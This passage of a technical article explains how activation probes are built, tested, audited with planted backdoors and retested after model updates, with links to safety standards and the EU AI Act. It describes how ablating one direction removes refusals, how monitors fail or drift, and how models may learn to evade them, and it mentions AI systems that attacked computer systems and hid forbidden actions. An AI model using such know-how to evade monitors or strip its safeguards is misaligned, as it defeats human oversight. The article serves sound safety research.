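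| What the monitor predicts | Visible information only | Activations only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes input | 38% | 50% | 64% |
| Refusal by the model | 61% | 72% | 72% |
| Agent obeys planted instructions | 5% | 5% | 3% |

(The last row is for Gao's main monitors, which read the activation at the final token. The monitor with an AUROC of 0.922 averaged the activations instead.)

Activations helped most on high-stakes inputs, but the text monitor used for comparison there relied only on words. For the other two tasks, Gao also gave the text monitor forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter language model, and the gain from activations was smaller or absent. The gain on high-stakes inputs fell from 26 percentage points to 8 at the 10% threshold, which was too small to distinguish from chance.

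Of the 969 requests in the refusal test, 207 had also appeared in the training data, so a monitor could have done well by memorising them. Gao repeated the comparison on the other 762, and using activations still raised the share caught from 62% to 71%.

Gao uses these results to decide how strong a claim each monitor can support. If a probe ranks new cases well, the activations contain accessible information about the hazard. If the probe also improves on a competent text check, it has some predictive value of its own. Developers also need a threshold fixed in advance, enough test cases and an acceptable false-alarm rate in use before they can claim that its alarms are dependable. The monitors for high-stakes inputs and refusals had predictive value of their own, while the two for agents only showed that the information was accessible.

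### Testing whether the signal causes the behaviour

Suppose engineers want a probe that detects when a model believes someone is monitoring it. They collect "monitored" and "unmonitored" prompts, and every monitored prompt happens to contain the same tag. A probe can reach an AUROC of 1 by detecting the tag, whatever the model believes. If the AUROC drops to 0.5 when the engineers delete the tag, the probe was relying on it. They should also test deleting other text of the same length, to check that the deletion itself didn't cause the drop.

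To find out whether the model uses the signal, researchers change the activations directly. They can remove a direction r, scaled to a magnitude of 1, from an activation h:

h′ = h − (h·r)r

If r is (0.6, 0.8) and h is (5, 10), then h·r is 11 and h′ is (−1.6, 1.2). The new activation, h′, has no component along r, because 0.6 × (−1.6) + 0.8 × 1.2 = 0. Researchers can also add a multiple of r to the activation. If removing the direction stops a behaviour and adding it produces the behaviour, the direction is probably part of the cause. Researchers need to repeat both steps with random directions for comparison, since any large change to the activations can disrupt a model.

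*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known positive result. In each of the 13 open chat models tested, which had up to 72 billion parameters, removing a single direction stopped the model from refusing harmful requests. Adding the direction made it refuse harmless ones.

A signal can be good for detection and poor for control, or the reverse. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons are usually worse detectors than trained classifiers but steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods.

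A probe that detects harmful requests probably doesn't need to read a signal that affects the model's behaviour. The harm lies in the request, so an accurate probe is useful even if the model ignores the signal. Causation matters for a probe that is supposed to detect deception or evaluation awareness, because the claim is about what drives the model. A signal that merely accompanied deception in the training examples could be absent the next time the model deceives. The experiment that suppressed evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 provides some causal evidence for that case.

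Acting on an accurate monitor's alarms does not necessarily improve outcomes. Gao cites work showing that a critic with an AUROC of 0.94 can make an agent less successful when the system acts on its warnings.

### Planting a hazard on purpose

Nobody has a complete list of the hidden flaws in a real model, so researchers can't count how many a monitor has missed. Instead, one team deliberately trains a model to have a flaw, such as a backdoor or a secret motive, and another team or an AI auditor tries to find it without knowing what it is.

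The audits of the model trained on the invented Oxford study were a test of this kind. At least 85% of the audits with a natural language autoencoder failed, and the researchers could tell only because they already knew the answer. A fair test should also include unaltered models, because otherwise an auditor that always reports a secret motive would get a perfect score.

One planted flaw says little about the next. If a monitor catches all n planted hazards, and these are independent and typical of the hazards it will meet, the lowest detection rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is

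lowest plausible rate = 0.05^(1/n)

For 20 hazards this is 86%, and for 59 it is 95%. Few published audits have used anything like that many different flaws.

Planted flaws may also be unusually easy to find. Shone and Dunlap's comparison of neurons before and after fine-tuning works because the flaw was introduced in a short, separate phase of training. If a flaw develops during the main training, there is no clean original to compare the model with. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues found that interpretability tools gave no advantage over the transcript when nobody had planted the behaviour. Planted-hazard tests are therefore better for showing that a monitor is weak than for showing that it is strong.

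### Testing again after an update

Companies often update their models and may leave the monitor unchanged. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tests whether a monitor still works after an update. Duan trained linear probes on two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then updated the models and ran the same probes again. The study covered four hazards, six layers, five versions of each probe and up to twelve updates, for a total of 2,520 comparisons.

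Some of the updates were quantization, which stores the weights with fewer digits so that the model is cheaper to run. Others were fine-tuning with LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones. QLoRA combines the two by fine-tuning a quantized model:

| Update | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
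| Quantization (three kinds) | −0.002 to −0.006 | 0.8–3.3% of cases | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.75% | 13.75% |

The type of hazard mattered almost as much as the type of update. Probes for personal data had a large drop in 57% of cases, compared with 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes inputs and 8% for telling unsafe prompts from similar safe ones. For high-stakes inputs, the median drop in AUROC was only 0.014, but the share of these inputs caught at a 1% false positive rate fell by about 12 percentage points.

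A model update can break a probe without removing any information. The earlier probe, with weights (1, 2) and constant −5.5, gave the average harmless activation, (1, 1), a score of −2.5. If fine-tuning adds (1, 1) to every activation, the average harmless activation becomes (2, 2) and scores 0.5, which triggers an alarm. Every score rises by 3, so the ranking and therefore the AUROC stay the same. An operator who checked only the AUROC would not notice the problem until false alarms started.

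In Duan's tests the AUROC fell, so the ranking had changed as well and a new threshold would not have been enough. New probes trained on the updated models recovered most of the loss, so the activations still contained the information, in a somewhat different direction. Realigning the new activations with the old ones, which requires no labelled examples, also repaired the old probes in all 111 cases that needed repair.

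Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, propose a probe that depends less on the coordinate system. They choose several hundred reference texts, called anchors, and describe each activation u by its angle to the activation v of every anchor:

angle = arccos(u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖))

If an activation u is (1, 0) and two anchor activations are (1, 1) and (0, 1), the angles between u and the anchors are 45° and 90°. Rotating all three activations together changes their entries but not these angles. After one fine-tuning, ordinary probes lost 8.1 points of AUROC on a 100-point scale, while probes that used angles lost less. Quantization alone did little harm, as in Duan's tests.

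Because the list of angles has the same length for every model, engineers can move such a probe to a different model. On one set of safety data, probes scored 0.949 on the model they were trained on. When Bakker and Louizos chose the most transferable probe and moved it to a new model, it scored 0.864 on average. On a set of trick questions, where the probe had to predict the correct answer, the score fell from 0.891 to 0.731. They add that a probe can fail on a new model even when that model clearly contains the information. An operator can set up the probe on a new model without labels, but needs some labels to confirm that it works.

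Duan recommends that developers retest their monitors after every fine-tuning. They can start with the monitors most likely to have failed, which Duan could partly predict from information available before the update. The study covered only two fairly small models, so its percentages may not apply to the largest ones, but retesting takes little effort.

### When real examples are scarce

All these tests need examples of the hazard, which are very scarce for the most serious hazards. Harmless data is plentiful. Goodfire notes that Anthropic's investigation of recent cybersecurity incidents involved 481 million transcripts. But Anthropic found one class of unwanted actions in less than 0.01% of completions in monitoring connected with its model Claude Mythos 5.1. At that rate, someone would have to read more than 590,000 random completions, on average, to find 59 cases.

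Developers find most test cases with the monitors they already have, so the test set leaves out whatever those monitors miss. A new monitor can then score well on it while missing the same things.

*Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2025) studies how to train probes to detect spam and dishonesty using one to ten positive examples and thousands of negative ones. Given so few positive examples, probes performed better on average when trained with many negative examples than with an equally small number.

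Adding positive examples generated by a language model helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones, but adding too many made the probes worse. Probes on larger models needed fewer positive examples, which is encouraging because developers most want to monitor larger models. However, both tasks are stand-ins for rare misalignment, and ten real cases of misalignment might have less in common than ten spam messages do.

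Training from a handful of examples also leaves almost none for testing. If a probe catches eight of ten new cases, the 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate runs from about 44% to 97%. Testing on synthetic examples can narrow the interval, but it then applies to the detection rate for synthetic examples, which may differ from the rate for real ones.

A model under training pressure may also come to evade a monitor, so results from before that training may not hold afterwards.

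### Anthropic's priorities in December 2026

Despite these difficulties, AI companies are relying more on internal monitors, partly because models' written reasoning may be getting harder to monitor. In the 3 December 2026 update on the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team, Lindsey gives GPT-6 Astra as a second example, besides Claude Mythos 5.2, of a model whose text reveals less of its thinking. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

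The team was also motivated by recent incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Lindsey points out that investigations of such incidents often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted, which a transcript may not reveal.

Anthropic has production monitors based on translated activations, and it has also monitored activations on a large scale in transcripts from reinforcement learning, where a problem may appear before a model reaches users. But Lindsey's team doesn't yet consider internal monitors reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Published tests give good reasons for this caution, including false details in translated activations and a number of probes that stopped working well after fine-tuning. For now, these monitors make more sense as an addition to text-based monitoring,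 because they then only have to catch some of what it misses.

The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), published a day before Lindsey's update, takes a similar view of the whole field. It describes many monitoring techniques as new, with poorly understood limits, and warns that some of the most useful ones could degrade as AI develops.

### What a safety case may claim from a monitor

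A safety case can claim that a monitor reduces a listed hazard by a measured amount under stated conditions. For Reflection AI's model Beam, the claim would be that the probe cuts the success rate of the replayed attacks from 8.27% to 0.56%, provided that the attacker doesn't know about the probe and the model hasn't changed since the test. If either condition fails, the safety case needs new evidence.

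The reduction also depends on more than the monitor's accuracy:

share of hazards prevented = coverage × true positive rate × share of alarms acted on in time

Suppose the monitor covers 95% of the traffic and catches 90% of the hazards there, and the response prevents harm from 98% of the hazards caught. Together, they prevent harm from about 84% of all hazards (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.98). About 16 of every 100 hazards still do harm, compared with the 10 one would expect from the monitor's test results alone.

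monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, divide the argument in a similar way for AI agents that work inside the companies that developed them. Their six claims include that monitors cover every setting in which the agents work, that they would detect an agent operating outside its developer's control, and that the monitors themselves are trustworthy. Companies often build these monitors from their own internal models, so the last claim needs its own evidence. The post proposes that independent evaluators work inside the company to test the claims, and Apollo Research has announced a first pilot with OpenAI.

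No monitor can support the claim that no hazards exist beyond those it checks for. A probe for computer attacks, however rarely it raises an alarm, provides no information about whether the network will give advice on poisons. Under Kurd and Kelly's four criteria, a monitor can help to show that a network avoids specified hazardous outputs, but not that its whole input-output mapping is correct.

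The completeness of the hazard list therefore needs a separate argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes one, with "Threat modeling is sufficient" as a separate claim from those about safeguards. The report rates catastrophic harm from known misalignment as "likely to be mitigated", but harm from unknown misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere as only "somewhat likely" to be. It lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, which would weaken much of the other evidence. Verbal grades like these are less precise than a detection rate, but there would be no evidence to support a precise figure for an unknown hazard.

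### Functional safety, cars and aircraft

Engineers in older industries start from the risk they can tolerate and work back to how reliable each safeguard must be. *Artificial Intelligence and Functional Safety*, by Wiggins and Hume, applies this approach to AI. Developers first define the system's purpose and the tolerable risk, then identify hazards, then add protective measures in layers and assess the whole system after each addition. For foreseeable misbehaviour, they consider how severe the consequences are, how often the conditions for it occur, how often those conditions lead to a hazard, and whether anyone can detect and limit it. A runtime monitor mostly affects this last factor.

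IEC 61508, the general international standard for functional safety, grades safety functions that act only on demand by their average probability of failing when needed. The lowest grade requires a probability below 1 in 10, the next below 1 in 100, and the third below 1 in 1,000. A monitor that catches 90% of hazards fails 1 time in 10, so it just misses the lowest grade, even with perfect hardware and an instant response.

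A monitor would have to catch all of 29 hazards to support a failure rate below 1 in 10, and all of 2,995 to support one below 1 in 1,000, by the same formula as for planted hazards. Such collections of real cases don't exist for the rare hazards of language models. The standard also sets requirements for how engineers design and develop a safety function, and a probe trained on labelled examples would have trouble meeting many of them.

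Wiggins and Hume also say that the alarm must come early enough for the system to reach a safe state before it enters the danger zone, and that the handover must not cause a failure itself. They warn that if a system keeps learning in use, the assumptions behind its safety assessment are valid only for a limited time. Duan's results extend this warning to systems that learn only when a developer fine-tunes them.

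For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, calls for safety requirements specific to the AI system, suitable data, verification, a structured assurance argument and measures during operation. A related standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, for example when a camera system fails to recognise an unusual vehicle. It calls for developers to reduce both known and unknown hazardous scenarios. Monitors built from labelled examples mainly help with the known scenarios, while those that flag unfamiliar activation patterns address the unknown ones, though with many errors.

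In its concept paper on machine learning, whose second issue appeared in 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks applicants to define the conditions in which a system may operate, and to monitor whether its inputs and outputs stay within the limits for which they have shown adequate performance. Dario and colleagues' first runway monitor, which checks the aircraft's position and attitude, follows this approach closely. The approach is much harder to apply to a general-purpose language model, because the developer can't write down comparable limits for everything people might type.

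### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts some of the same ideas into law for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or as safety components of certain products. Providers must manage known and reasonably foreseeable risks throughout the system's life. They must also design the system to keep logs automatically, let people oversee and stop it, and reach a declared level of accuracy.

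These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment, postponed them to December 2027 for AI systems used for listed purposes such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

The Act doesn't require anyone to examine a network's internals, so a provider could comply without extracting any functions. An internal monitor could still help, for example by adding its alarms to the logs or signalling to a human overseer when to step in. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, but a change doesn't count as substantial if the provider planned for it in the original assessment. A provider who expects to fine-tune a model regularly would therefore do well to include tests of the monitors in the changes planned for in that assessment.
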